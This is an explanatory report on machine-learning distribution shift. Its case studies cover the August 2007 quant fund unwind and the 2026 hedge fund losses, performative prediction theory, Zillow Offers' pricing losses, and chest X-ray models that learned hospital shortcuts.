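| | Contrarian strategy | The same at 8 to 1 | S&P 500 |
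|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

Monday looked ordinary. The strategy lost money on Tuesday and Wednesday while the market rose, and by Wednesday one real fund, Highbridge Statistical Opportunities, was down 18% for the month. The wider market fell only on Thursday, when there was also bad news from outside the quantitative funds. For example, the French bank BNP Paribas had stopped withdrawals from three mortgage-related funds.

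The strategy lost 6.85% before leverage over the three days. Its daily return had a standard deviation of 0.52% in 2006, which equals 0.90% over three days (0.52% × √3) if daily returns are independent. The loss was 7.6 times that three-day standard deviation. The strategy recovered most of the loss on Friday.

How much a fund recovered depended on whether it still held its positions. With leverage of 8 to 1, a fund that kept its positions all week would have lost 5.5%. One that halved them before Friday would have lost 14.6%, and one that closed them all would have lost 23.6%. Many managers reduced their positions, either from caution or because their lenders' limits required it.

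### How one fund's sales can spread

Khandani and Lo call their explanation the unwind hypothesis. It goes like this:

1. At least one large fund sells off a market-neutral portfolio quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage securities in July. It sells the shares it owns and buys back the ones it has sold short.
2. Similar funds lose on both sides, because the shares they own fall and the shares they have sold short rise.
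3. The losses raise these funds' leverage. The fund with $25 million of capital now has $22 million supporting $200 million of positions, or 9.1 to 1. To return to 8 to 1 it must close $24 million of positions, eight times what it lost.
4. These trades push prices further in the same direction, so other funds lose more and sell in turn.
5. The selling ends, or new buyers notice that prices are out of line, and prices recover.

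Several details of the week support this. The market rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so investors were probably not selling large ordinary portfolios. Losses were among the worst in medium-sized companies, where such strategies had been profitable and a big fund could still trade in volume. The rebound also suggests that the sellers had needed cash, since bad news about the companies would have lowered prices for longer.

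Funds could own similar portfolios without copying each other, because their researchers studied the same historical data and found the same patterns. Many funds also used the same few commercial programs to control risk. In August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was collapsing, the contrarian strategy kept making money on most days. Khandani and Lo think that fewer funds combined bonds with market-neutral share trading at that time, and that less money and less leverage were involved.

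### Factor portfolios and the two unwinds

In a second paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) looked at trades minute by minute. They simulated five portfolios of the kind quantitative funds were likely to hold. For each, they ranked about 1,500 US companies by one measure, bought the top tenth and sold the bottom tenth short. Three measures compared a company's accounting value, earnings or cash flow with its share price. The other two were price momentum and earnings momentum (unusual recent growth in earnings).

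The three value portfolios had been falling slowly since the start of July. With 8-to-1 leverage, the one based on accounting value would have lost 24% between the morning of 1 August and the close on 7 August. The price momentum portfolio would have lost about 31% on 8 and 9 August. By the close on Monday 13 August, all five portfolios were within 2% of their value on the morning of 8 August.

Khandani and Lo also checked trading volume, because falling portfolios do not prove that anyone was selling them. If funds were closing these positions, shares ranked near the top or bottom should have traded more than those in the middle. The rankings explained over 10% of the variation in turnover between companies in early August, and had never explained more than 5% before July.

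A second simulation imitated a market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy from sellers and sell to buyers. Every five minutes it bought the tenth of shares that had just fallen most and sold short the tenth that had just risen most. It had made money steadily in July. On 8 August it lost an average of 0.19% per five-minute holding, and it kept losing until the 13th. From these results, Khandani and Lo date two waves of selling:

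- **1 August, 10:45 to 11:30 a.m.** The portfolios that used accounting value and earnings fell suddenly, and the other three rose slightly.
- **6 August, from the opening until about 1 p.m.** The five-minute strategy lost money that day among the extreme shares on all five measures, and the selling looked heaviest in financial companies.

The daily figures had shown a small gain on that Monday. Only the minute-by-minute data revealed that the second wave had already begun.

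Khandani and Lo suspect that hedge funds withdrawing from market making also contributed to the crash on the 8th. The funds had taken over much of this work but, unlike official market makers, could stop at any time, and some may have done so after losing money on Monday and Tuesday. The timing only partly fits this explanation. Trades had moved prices more than usual since late July, which would be expected if buyers were scarce, but the sharpest further increase in this effect came on the 10th, the day of the rebound. Staying in the market was profitable. A contrarian portfolio set up at the close on 8 August and held for five days earned 8.2% before leverage.

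All this evidence comes from simulations, because Khandani and Lo did not see any fund's trading records. In 2007 they wrote that some people in the industry knew what had happened, but a year later they doubted that even those people knew all of it. They could not say who sold first, or whether anyone was forced to. Several managers might have decided separately to borrow less, without realising how many others held the same shares.

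### Whether the models failed in 2007

The simulated strategies are fixed statistical rules, with much less learned from data than in modern machine learning. The contrarian rule has no trained weights, but like a learned model, it relies on a past relationship continuing to hold.

The rule uses how a share did yesterday, compared with the average, to predict how it will do today. Normally a share that does poorly one day tends to do slightly better the next, but for a few days that relation reversed, and on 8 and 9 August a poor day predicted another fall. This change in the relation between input and outcome was concept shift. If the unwind hypothesis is right, the shift was self-induced, because funds following similar rules caused it by selling.

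The shift was brief. Between 13 and 31 August the contrarian strategy earned about 0.18% a day, slightly more than its average for the year. Retraining on the week of losses would have fitted a model to trends just as they stopped.

Khandani and Lo use a thought experiment to show that even a meaningless signal could produce such losses. In it, many funds buy shares with odd identification numbers and sell short those with even numbers. If one large fund closes its positions, all the others lose money. The loss depends on how many funds hold the portfolio and how fast one of them closes its positions, not on how well identification numbers predict returns.

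The failure of the funds' risk models is harder to excuse. David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve with the assumed spread, even one such day would be almost impossible in the lifetime of the universe, so the assumption must have been wrong. The models estimated risk from past price movements, which included no mass sale by similar funds. Contrarian trading also smooths out price movements, so its growth made the strategy look safer and seemed to justify more leverage.

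Trading volume reached record levels from the week of 23 July, and the value portfolios had been losing money for a month. But a manager who noticed these warning signs could not see how much rival funds held or owed. Goldman Sachs's fund management arm later concluded that nobody could have forecast the scale of the selling.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a formal definition of one kind of self-induced shift. They write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and right answers that results from using that model. In the ordinary theory of machine learning, D is the same for every θ. Here the choice of model changes the data, so the expected loss in use is

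PR(θ) = the average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

They call this the performative risk. There are then two different senses in which a model can be best:

- A **stable** model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that it brings about itself. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
- An **optimal** model has the lowest performative risk, when every candidate is judged on the data that it would bring about.

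Their example is a biased coin. The input X is either 1 or −1, and the model gives the probability of heads as 0.5 + θX. The true probability is 0.5 + μX + εθX, where μ is the real effect of X and ε measures how strongly the forecast influences the coin. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the results are:

| Model | θ | Forecast when X = 1 | True probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
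| Trained before any use | 0.100 | 60.0% | 62.0% | 0.2360 |
| Stable | 0.125 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.2344 |
| Optimal | 0.167 | 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.2333 |

The stable model predicts the coin's bias exactly, but the optimal model has a lower error even though it overstates the bias. This is because its forecasts push the coin further from 50:50, which makes the coin easier to predict.

Repeated retraining moves θ from 0.100 to 0.120, then 0.124, and on towards the stable value of 0.125, but it never reaches the optimal value. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that until this process settles, the model in use has always been fitted to earlier data.

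In a market, the feedback usually has the opposite sign because trading on a signal weakens it. With ε = −0.5, retraining moves θ from 0.100 to 0.050, then to 0.075, and eventually to 0.067, so traders alternately rely on the signal too much and too little. With ε = −1.5, the swings would grow each time. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data, but it may not converge if either condition fails. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves convergence to stability for a broad class of methods that keep updating as data arrive, whatever form D takes.

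### Where the theory fits a market

Perdomo and colleagues list share prices among their examples, and their theory describes fairly well how a popular signal slowly loses its predictive power. It also applies to a single large buyer whose model affects the prices it is later trained on, as Zillow's did with house prices.

The theory is harder to apply to August 2007, because it requires the same model to produce the same distribution each time it is used. Funds presumably used much the same models on 8 August as on 8 July, but their results were very different because someone was selling in August. A fund's data depend on every fund's model, capital and borrowing. θ could include all of these, but then no single fund could choose or even observe it.

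Stability is also a weak guarantee of safety here. If many funds held the same shares at 8-to-1 leverage, the market could look stable for years, with each fund's retraining returning the same model, until one fund needed cash. All the funds would be safer if they all borrowed less. But as Khandani and Lo point out, each could then earn more by borrowing more while the others held back, so the funds face a prisoner's dilemma.

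### The losses of 2026

In 2026 the crowded positions were in companies that investors expected to profit from AI. Goldman Sachs, which lends to hedge funds and handles their trades, reports daily averages for three types of share fund: stock-picking funds, in which people choose the shares; systematic funds, which use models; and multi-strategy funds, which divide their money among many teams to spread the risk.

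From the COVID-19 pandemic to the end of 2025, the three types of fund never all lost more than 0.8% on the same day. In 2026 they all did on 4 February, 28 July and 15 October, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026). On 15 October, stock pickers lost 0.9% and the other two types about 1% each. Funds had been net sellers of Goldman's list of about 100 AI-related shares for the previous five trading days, mainly by selling shares they owned.

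A fourth such day followed on 22 October, with larger losses. Stock pickers lost 1.4%, systematic funds 1.3% and multi-strategy funds 1.9%, according to *对冲基金三大股票策略首次同日跌超1% 多策略平台下跌1.9%* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst daily losses since Covid as tech rout deepens* (2026) attributes that day's fall to doubts about whether spending on AI infrastructure could last, and says funds responded by cutting leverage. Trend-following funds, which bet that recent price movements will continue, had their worst week in two years, according to Reuters' *Trend hedge funds saw worst week since 2024 as AI stocks fell* (2026).

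Over October as a whole, an index of market-neutral share funds fell 2.48%, while the S&P 500 fell 0.87%, according to preliminary figures in Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October* (2026). The article reports that this was the index's worst October on record and that the loss was among the weakest tenth of monthly returns in the past ten years. The second comparison is more useful because it covers every month of the year.

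China's quantitative funds lost much more. Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that all six types of fund that only buy shares fell more than 10% in October. Those tied to the CSI 1000, an index of smaller companies, fell 16.7%. Most of these losses came from the fall in the market, since no type trailed its index by more than 4.4 percentage points. For the CSI 1000 funds, the index accounts for at least 12.3 of the 16.7 points. Market-neutral funds lost 3% to 5%.

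### Model failure or crowding in 2026

In 2007 almost all the damage fell on quantitative funds, but on both October days human stock pickers lost about as much as the systematic funds. This is evidence against a fault specific to models. Bruno Schneller of the investment firm Erlen Capital, quoted by HedgeCo.Net, said the sell-off exposed how much of the industry was trading one theme through portfolios that looked different on paper.

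Still, people and models can make the same mistake. In 2026 momentum models favoured AI shares because their prices had risen, and many stock pickers had bought the same shares because they believed in the companies. Institutional Investor reports that the momentum trade reversed in October, so models that relied on it made bad forecasts. All six types of Chinese fund also did worse than their indexes. This suggests a problem with their choice of shares, although forced selling of those shares would have the same effect.

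The comparison between people and models also leaves out risk. Investors pay market-neutral funds to avoid losses of this kind, and a 0.87% fall in the S&P 500 cannot by itself explain a 2.48% loss. Either the funds had chosen the wrong shares or their risk models had underestimated how many other funds held the same ones. The 2007 funds made the second error, and this time the crowding was easier to see. According to Hedgeweek, Masaki Gotoh of TriVista Capital in Tokyo said the firm had been reducing its technology hardware holdings since late June because too much money was concentrated in AI.

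In 2007 the quick rebound was the best evidence for forced selling. October 2026 had no comparable recovery within the week. Losses on the 22nd were larger than those on the 15th, and a group of 68 Chinese funds tied to the CSI 1000 lost an average of 9.3% in the last week of the month. Investors also had a real reason to value AI companies less, and prices that fall for such a reason need not recover. Crowding and leverage probably made the losses larger, but group averages cannot show by how much, or what part machine learning played. Measuring either would take a simulation like Khandani and Lo's, using the signals funds relied on in 2026.

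## Zillow's home-buying programme, 2018 to 2021

From April 2018 to November 2021, Zillow, which runs the most visited property website in the United States, had a business called Zillow Offers that made cash offers to homeowners, repaired the houses it bought and put them back on the market. Companies that do this with pricing software are known as iBuyers. Opendoor and Offerpad had started a few years before Zillow. Unlike a fund, which can sell a mispriced share in seconds, an iBuyer that overpays for a house may be stuck with it for months.

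In 2021 Zillow's Homes division, which was mostly Zillow Offers, lost $881 million before tax, according to Zillow's annual report, *Form 10-K*. When the company announced on 2 November that it would close Zillow Offers, its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated" (Zillow, 2021). The company laid off about a quarter of its staff, or 2,000 people according to Fortune (2022).

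On that day's earnings call, Barton said the company could fix its forecasts in most markets (Zillow, 2021). But he said the business would make steady profits only at ten or twenty times its size, where a bad forecast could endanger the whole company.

### How Zillow priced a house

The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), an order in a lawsuit by Zillow's investors, summarises their account of how an offer came about:

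1. An owner looked up the Zestimate, Zillow's published estimate of what a house is worth today, and asked for an offer.
2. A pricing expert adjusted the estimate.
3. Computer models estimated how long the house would take to sell and how much its value would change in that time.
4. Zillow made an offer. If the owner accepted, it bought the house, renovated it and listed it for sale.

From February 2021, owners in some areas could get an initial offer without a pricing expert.

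The third step was the difficult one. Barton said on the call that the business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead, and that Zillow aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even on the average house. If a model estimates a house's current value correctly but predicts that prices will rise 6% before the resale, and they rise only 2%, Zillow pays about 4% too much, twice the 2% it aimed to stay within.

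### What the published accuracy measured

According to Zillow's annual report, the Zestimate had a median error of 2.65% for houses listed for sale and 7.26% for other houses. Half of the estimates in each group were within that percentage of the sale price.

The lower figure has little relevance to Zillow Offers. A listed house has an asking price, which is a strong clue to the sale price, and many owners go to an iBuyer to avoid listing. The 7.26% figure is more relevant. If the errors follow a bell curve, it implies a standard deviation of about 10.8%, though a pricing expert would presumably have reduced that. Both figures measure errors in estimating a house's value at the time of sale, not in forecasting it months ahead.

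The figures may overstate the accuracy of Zestimates even for current values. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market* (2023) presents evidence that buyers and sellers rely on Zestimates, and that Zestimates respond to new sales nearby. An estimate that is too high can then raise the sale price and appear accurate, a form of performative prediction. The study also finds that the algorithm's stated confidence dropped abruptly in June 2021, when Zillow released a major update, and concludes that the earlier version had been overconfident.

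### Price growth in 2021

The figures below come from Zillow's filings and shareholder letters and from the investors' *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022). The last purchase figure is an estimate based on the change in Zillow's inventory of houses.

| 2021 | Houses bought | Houses sold | Homes division's loss before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 5,661 | 4,051 | $118 million |
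| July to September | 9,680 | 3,032 | $422 million |
| October to December | about 8,000 | 8,353 | $342 million |

The value of Zillow's unsold houses and other inventory rose from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion nine months later, according to Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results*.

On the earnings call, the finance chief said that price growth had outrun Zillow's forecasts in the first half of the year. Houses therefore resold for more than expected, and the average return per house, before interest, was 5.76% in the second quarter. Zillow then bought faster. Prices rose much more slowly in the second half, and the company found that it had paid more for houses than it could expect to get back. In the fourth quarter it lost 6.19%, or $24,738, on the average house sold, according to Zillow's *4Q21 Shareholder Letter* (2022).

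This was concept shift, because the same house with the same recent price history now had a different likely price a few months ahead. The relation between price history and future price changed twice, first in Zillow's favour and then against it. The June update may have increased Zillow's losses from the second change. Zillow had designed it to react faster to market trends, and a model that quickly picks up rapid growth will also project that growth forward just as it ends.

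House prices did not crash. *Zillow changes its 2022 real estate outlook* (Lambert, 2021) reported that two weeks after the closure, the company's researchers raised their forecast of US price growth over the next 12 months to 13.6%, from 11.7% in September. Zillow's own houses also sold for more than it had expected. It had forecast a further write-down of $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, but the actual figure was only $93 million. So its forecasts were too low in the spring, too high in the summer and too low again in November.

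### Why owners accept the wrong offers

Zillow could have overpaid even if price growth had never changed. Suppose each offer equals the house's true value plus a normally distributed error, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5% of that value. If owners know what their houses are worth and sell only when the offer is higher, Zillow buys only the houses it overvalues, paying about 4% too much on average.

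Half of the offers are too high, and Zillow buys those houses. It buys none of the houses for which it offered too little, so the low offers cannot balance the high ones. The average overpayment is the average of the upper half of the bell curve:

5% × √(2/π) = 5% × 0.798 ≈ 4.0%

A 4% overpayment is $16,000 on a $400,000 house, which was roughly the average price of the houses Zillow sold in late 2021. The overpayment is proportional to the standard deviation, so a standard deviation of 10.8% would make it 8.6%.

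A test on past sales would not reveal this, because past sales include the houses whose owners would have turned Zillow down, and the average error across all houses is zero. In a GeekWire commentary, the founder of Farecast, a company that predicted airfares, points out that Zillow had every opportunity to test its algorithm on historical sales, and attributes the failure to homeowners' behaviour.

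Among houses with the same recorded features, the ones Zillow bought were worth less than the ones in its test data. P(Y|X) therefore differed between the two groups, as in concept shift, but the difference was present from the first day of trading and didn't require any change in the housing market. Economists call this problem adverse selection, and it can affect anyone who trades with people who know more about the goods.

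The obvious defence is to bid low. Barton said that only about 10% of serious sellers took Zillow's offer. In the example, 10% of owners would accept if the average offer were 6.4% below the true value, and Zillow would still overpay by 2.4% on the houses it bought. Low bids also annoy sellers, and Barton mentioned that disappointing the 90% who declined damaged the brand.

### Evidence from other home buyers

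Unlike in the example, real owners will accept somewhat less than full value for a quick sale. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) examined sales from 2013 to 2018 in five US housing markets, including Phoenix and Las Vegas. iBuyers paid 3.6% less than other buyers for houses with the same recorded features in the same postal area, and resold for about 5% more than they had paid. Some of the 3.6% may reflect problems that the records don't show, such as a leaking roof or an awful neighbour.

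Their other results suggest that iBuyers took adverse selection seriously. Recorded features and location explained over 80% of the variation in the prices of iBuyers' deals, compared with 68% for other sales. iBuyers bought nothing from the quarter of houses that were hardest to price by formula. Among the houses they bought, they earned less on those that were harder to price.

Buchak and colleagues also simulated a housing market in which an iBuyer needs 15 days to complete a purchase. When a normal sale takes about 90 days, the iBuyer's speed is worth paying for. If a normal sale takes only 30 days, owners of good houses prefer to list them. The iBuyer's market share then falls almost to zero, and about 80% of the houses that look good to it are actually bad.

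The real market moved in this direction just before Zillow's largest purchases. The share of US metropolitan areas where the typical listed house found a buyer within 30 days rose from 5% in June 2020 to 67% a year later. So the boom probably made selection worse, regardless of its effect on Zillow's price forecasts. In the simulation, the right response is to buy fewer houses.

### Offers above the model's price

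Zillow bought more homes. *What Went Wrong With Zillow* (Parker and Putzier, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation quoted in the investors' complaint, reported that the company had added automatic increases to the prices its analysts suggested. One of these increases could add as much as 7%. Employees called the plan Project Ketchup because it was meant to help Zillow catch up with Opendoor. According to the court order, the investors allege that Zillow raised its offers by an average of 4% to 8% from around the start of June until August.

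These are allegations, supported by former employees. In 2022 the court let most of the case proceed, but at that stage a judge has to assume that the investors' allegations are true. The trial is due in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

Some increase was reasonable, because Zillow's forecasts had been lagging behind the market and the prices they produced in the spring were too low. But a correction for slow forecasts should have shrunk as growth slowed, and the complaint describes increases intended to meet a target for purchases.

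The selection example shows how expensive such a policy can be. Suppose Zillow starts with offers that average 6.4% below true value and raises them all by 6 percentage points. The share of owners who accept rises from 10% to 47%, and the average overpayment rises from 2.4% to 3.8%. Zillow now buys nearly five times as many houses and overpays more on the average house, so its total overpayment is between seven and eight times what it was. The real acceptance rate cannot have risen nearly this much, since Barton still put it at about 10% in November, though Zillow's purchases did increase fivefold between the first quarter and the third.

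According to the complaint, Zillow also tried to make its offers more attractive by deducting less for renovation, so it ordered less work and paid contractors less. Contractors began refusing jobs, and houses stood empty. The complaint cites a Business Insider report that each empty house cost about $225 a day to hold. At that rate, a 60-day delay costs $13,500, or more than 3% of the price of a $400,000 house, and exposes the company to changes in house prices for two more months. Zillow blamed the delays on a labour shortage and its own failure to expand its operations quickly enough.

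### The warning signs

In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought more than three houses for each one it sold, so it had committed most of the money before it could tell from resale prices whether it was paying too much.

The share of owners who accept an offer is available much sooner. In August the finance chief told investors that better pricing models had brought "rapid gains in conversion rates", meaning that more owners were accepting. Overpaying has the same effect, so a company that buys from well-informed sellers should find such gains worrying. Zillow could have checked whether it was overpaying by having independent valuers look at a random sample of the houses it had just bought.

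According to the complaint, employees objected to the prices in meetings and chat channels, and their managers told them the model was working as intended. By 4 October, two weeks before Zillow stopped signing new contracts, analysts at the bank RBC had concluded from listings in the Phoenix area that the company had paid too much for many of its houses there.

### How much of the loss shift explains

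Other iBuyers faced the same slowdown, but Opendoor and Offerpad stayed in business. Across the industry, the median markup between purchase and resale fell from 6.7% in the second quarter to 1.8% in the third, according to Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report*. In several cities, the typical house sold at a loss.

Buchak and colleagues, citing a newspaper report, write that the other companies seem to have cut their purchases in late 2021 while Zillow kept expanding. The cuts can only have come late in the year, because iBuyers bought 27,244 houses in the third quarter, a record share of the market, and companies other than Zillow bought about 17,600 of them.

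Zillow's return on an average house fell by about 12 percentage points between the second quarter and the fourth. If the industry's drop of 4.9 points measures the slowdown's effect on all companies, distribution shift accounts for roughly two fifths of Zillow's fall. The alleged increases of 4% to 8% are about the right size to explain the rest. Selection lowers returns in every quarter, so it can explain the fall only to the extent that it got worse.

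Zillow wrote down its houses by $408 million over the year. If shift caused two fifths of that, it accounts for about $165 million, or a fifth of the division's $881 million loss. That estimate could be too low, because the industry figures stop a quarter earlier, before the slowdown had reached all of Zillow's houses, or too high, because they include Zillow's own sales. If the price increases and selection had played no part, shift could explain the whole $408 million, which is less than half of the loss.

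Most of the remainder went on staff, selling costs, interest and the closure. The division had lost $320 million in 2020, when the pandemic interrupted its buying. That was about $60,000 for every house it sold, slightly more than in 2021. It also lost money in the first half of 2021, even though prices were rising faster than its models predicted, which was in its favour.

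## Chest X-ray models moved to new hospitals

Hospitals differ in their patients, scanners and how staff take and label images, so an imaging model trained at one hospital will face some distribution shift at almost any other. External validation measures the effect by testing the model on images from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. When Zech, Badgeley and colleagues published *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* in 2018, they knew of no earlier study that had externally validated an X-ray model.

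### Pneumonia models at three hospital systems

The team collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources, with labels based on radiologists' written reports.

| | X-rays | Patients | Average age | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 30,805 | 47 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 12,904 | 63 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 50 | 1.0% |

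Zech and colleagues give two reasons for Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate. Most of its X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The program that labeled its reports also counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. This labeling difference is concept shift, because the same image could be labeled pneumonia at Mount Sinai but not at the NIH.

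The team trained convolutional neural networks, the usual image models at the time, on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. They tested each network on patients who were not in its training data. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a model gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

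| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai models each did clearly worse at the other's hospital. Their lower scores at Indiana could be due to chance, since only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

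The model trained on both hospitals had by far the best internal score, an AUC of 0.931, but at each hospital it did about as well as the model trained only there. Its higher overall score came from comparisons between X-rays from different hospitals. About 91% of the pneumonia images were from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the images without pneumonia were from the NIH. So in about 73% of the pairs used to calculate the AUC, a model could get the order right just by recognising the hospitals. Zech and colleagues found that ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

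The 0.931 was therefore misleading, and the drop to 0.815 at Indiana doesn't mean that the model read lungs worse there. It did better at Indiana than either of the other two models, though with 39 cases that could be luck.

### How a shortcut forms

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. To test whether X-rays contained one, Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital each image came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%) and 737 of 771 Indiana images (95.6%).

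One clue to the hospital was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, because tokens look different at different hospitals. But the network could also identify the hospital without the token. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspect that small differences in scanning, processing or file compression also revealed the hospital.

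In the combined training data, the odds of pneumonia were about 43 times higher at Mount Sinai than at the NIH. A network lowers its average loss by raising its pneumonia score whenever it recognises a Mount Sinai image, so training reinforces that behaviour. The hospital's style is visible across most of the image, while pneumonia may be a faint patch. The team had also shrunk every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which removes some of the detail a radiologist would use.

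A held-out test cannot reveal this shortcut, because the test images come from the same two hospitals, each with the same pneumonia rate as in the training data. The shortcut also differs from overfitting, because the link between hospital and pneumonia is real and holds for new patients at those hospitals.

The problem can also arise within a single hospital. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency ones with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common among inpatients (41.1%) than emergency patients (32.8%). The researchers later discovered that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. If a model relied on such differences, moving a scanner to another floor could change its diagnoses.

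Some shortcuts exist at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It might then score well across hospitals but miss untreated emergency patients, for whom a diagnosis is most useful.

### Varying the pneumonia rates

To test whether different pneumonia rates cause the shortcut, Zech and colleagues built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from the NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every dataset, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed. In the table below, the column for ranking by hospital alone is calculated from the rates, and the last two columns are the team's results.

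| Rate at NIH | Rate at Mount Sinai | AUC from hospital alone | Network, both hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the internal and external scores were almost the same. As the difference between the rates grew, the internal score rose, but the score at Indiana did not improve. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia, because little else differed between the datasets.

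It is less certain that the shortcut made the networks worse at Indiana. The AUC there fell from 0.732 (95% confidence interval 0.645 to 0.819) to as low as 0.641 (0.552 to 0.730), but the two intervals overlap.

### What COVID-19 detectors relied on

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They often took their COVID-19 images from one collection and their other images from a different one, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly.

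In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using two separate datasets. The first combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific papers, with the NIH X-rays, all taken before the pandemic. The second came from the Valencia region of Spain. A model trained on the first dataset lost half of its predictive performance on the second. Models trained on the Spanish dataset also did badly on the first, which surprised the team because the Spanish X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from the same region.

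The team considered other explanations for the gap. Simpler models had the same gap, so the size of the network didn't explain it. Concept shift was also possible, because papers tend to print X-rays with visible disease, while the Spanish labels relied on laboratory tests and could include patients with normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when they counted only the Spanish cases in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

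To find out what the models relied on, DeGrave and colleagues used three methods:

- **Saliency maps** estimate how much each pixel affects the output. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, printed arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart.
- **Image-generating networks** learned to make an X-ray without COVID-19 look like one with it, and the reverse. They made the lungs cloudier or clearer, which is a real sign of the disease. They also added or removed markers and altered the borders.
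- **Manual edits** changed one feature at a time. Swapping the left-right markers between two X-rays raised the model's odds of COVID-19 about a million times for the negative image and cut them about 280 times for the positive one. The team compared this with swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four had a larger effect on the negative image, and none did on the positive one.

The manual edits are the most convincing evidence because they show that the marker itself changed the model's prediction, while a saliency map only shows which parts of an image the model is sensitive to. But the size of the effect comes from a single pair of images, so it may not be typical.

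DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Half of the performance disappeared at new hospitals, and some of the rest probably came from shortcuts that work at both the original and new hospitals. For example, networks could still recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front. The team didn't measure how much these shortcuts contributed, so "minority" is an inference. Still, a good result in external validation does not prove that a model is detecting disease in the lungs.

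Better data collection can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks trained to respond to a single image property, such as sharpness. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images in a dataset from the others, a diagnostic model can use the same property. Sharpness and contrast worked as shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets could still contain other shortcuts.

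### When only the disease rate changes

A model with no shortcuts can still mislead a hospital where the disease is rarer. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it detects 90% of ill patients, and 90% specificity, meaning that it clears 90% of healthy ones. For every 1,000 patients it gives these results:

| | 30% of patients ill | 3% of patients ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients who test positive | 270 | 27 |
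| Healthy patients who test positive | 70 | 97 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 79% | 22% |

This is label shift. There are now far more healthy patients to give false alarms.

The share of a model's positive results that are correct depends on how common the disease is, which may not be clear from published figures. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2022) tested a commercial model on 948 emergency patients who were short of breath. The model had an AUC of 0.923, a sensitivity of 95.4% and a specificity of 66.0%, and 80.2% of its positive results were correct. These figures imply that about 59% of the patients had signs of infection. If 3% did, and the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, 8% of its positive results would be correct.

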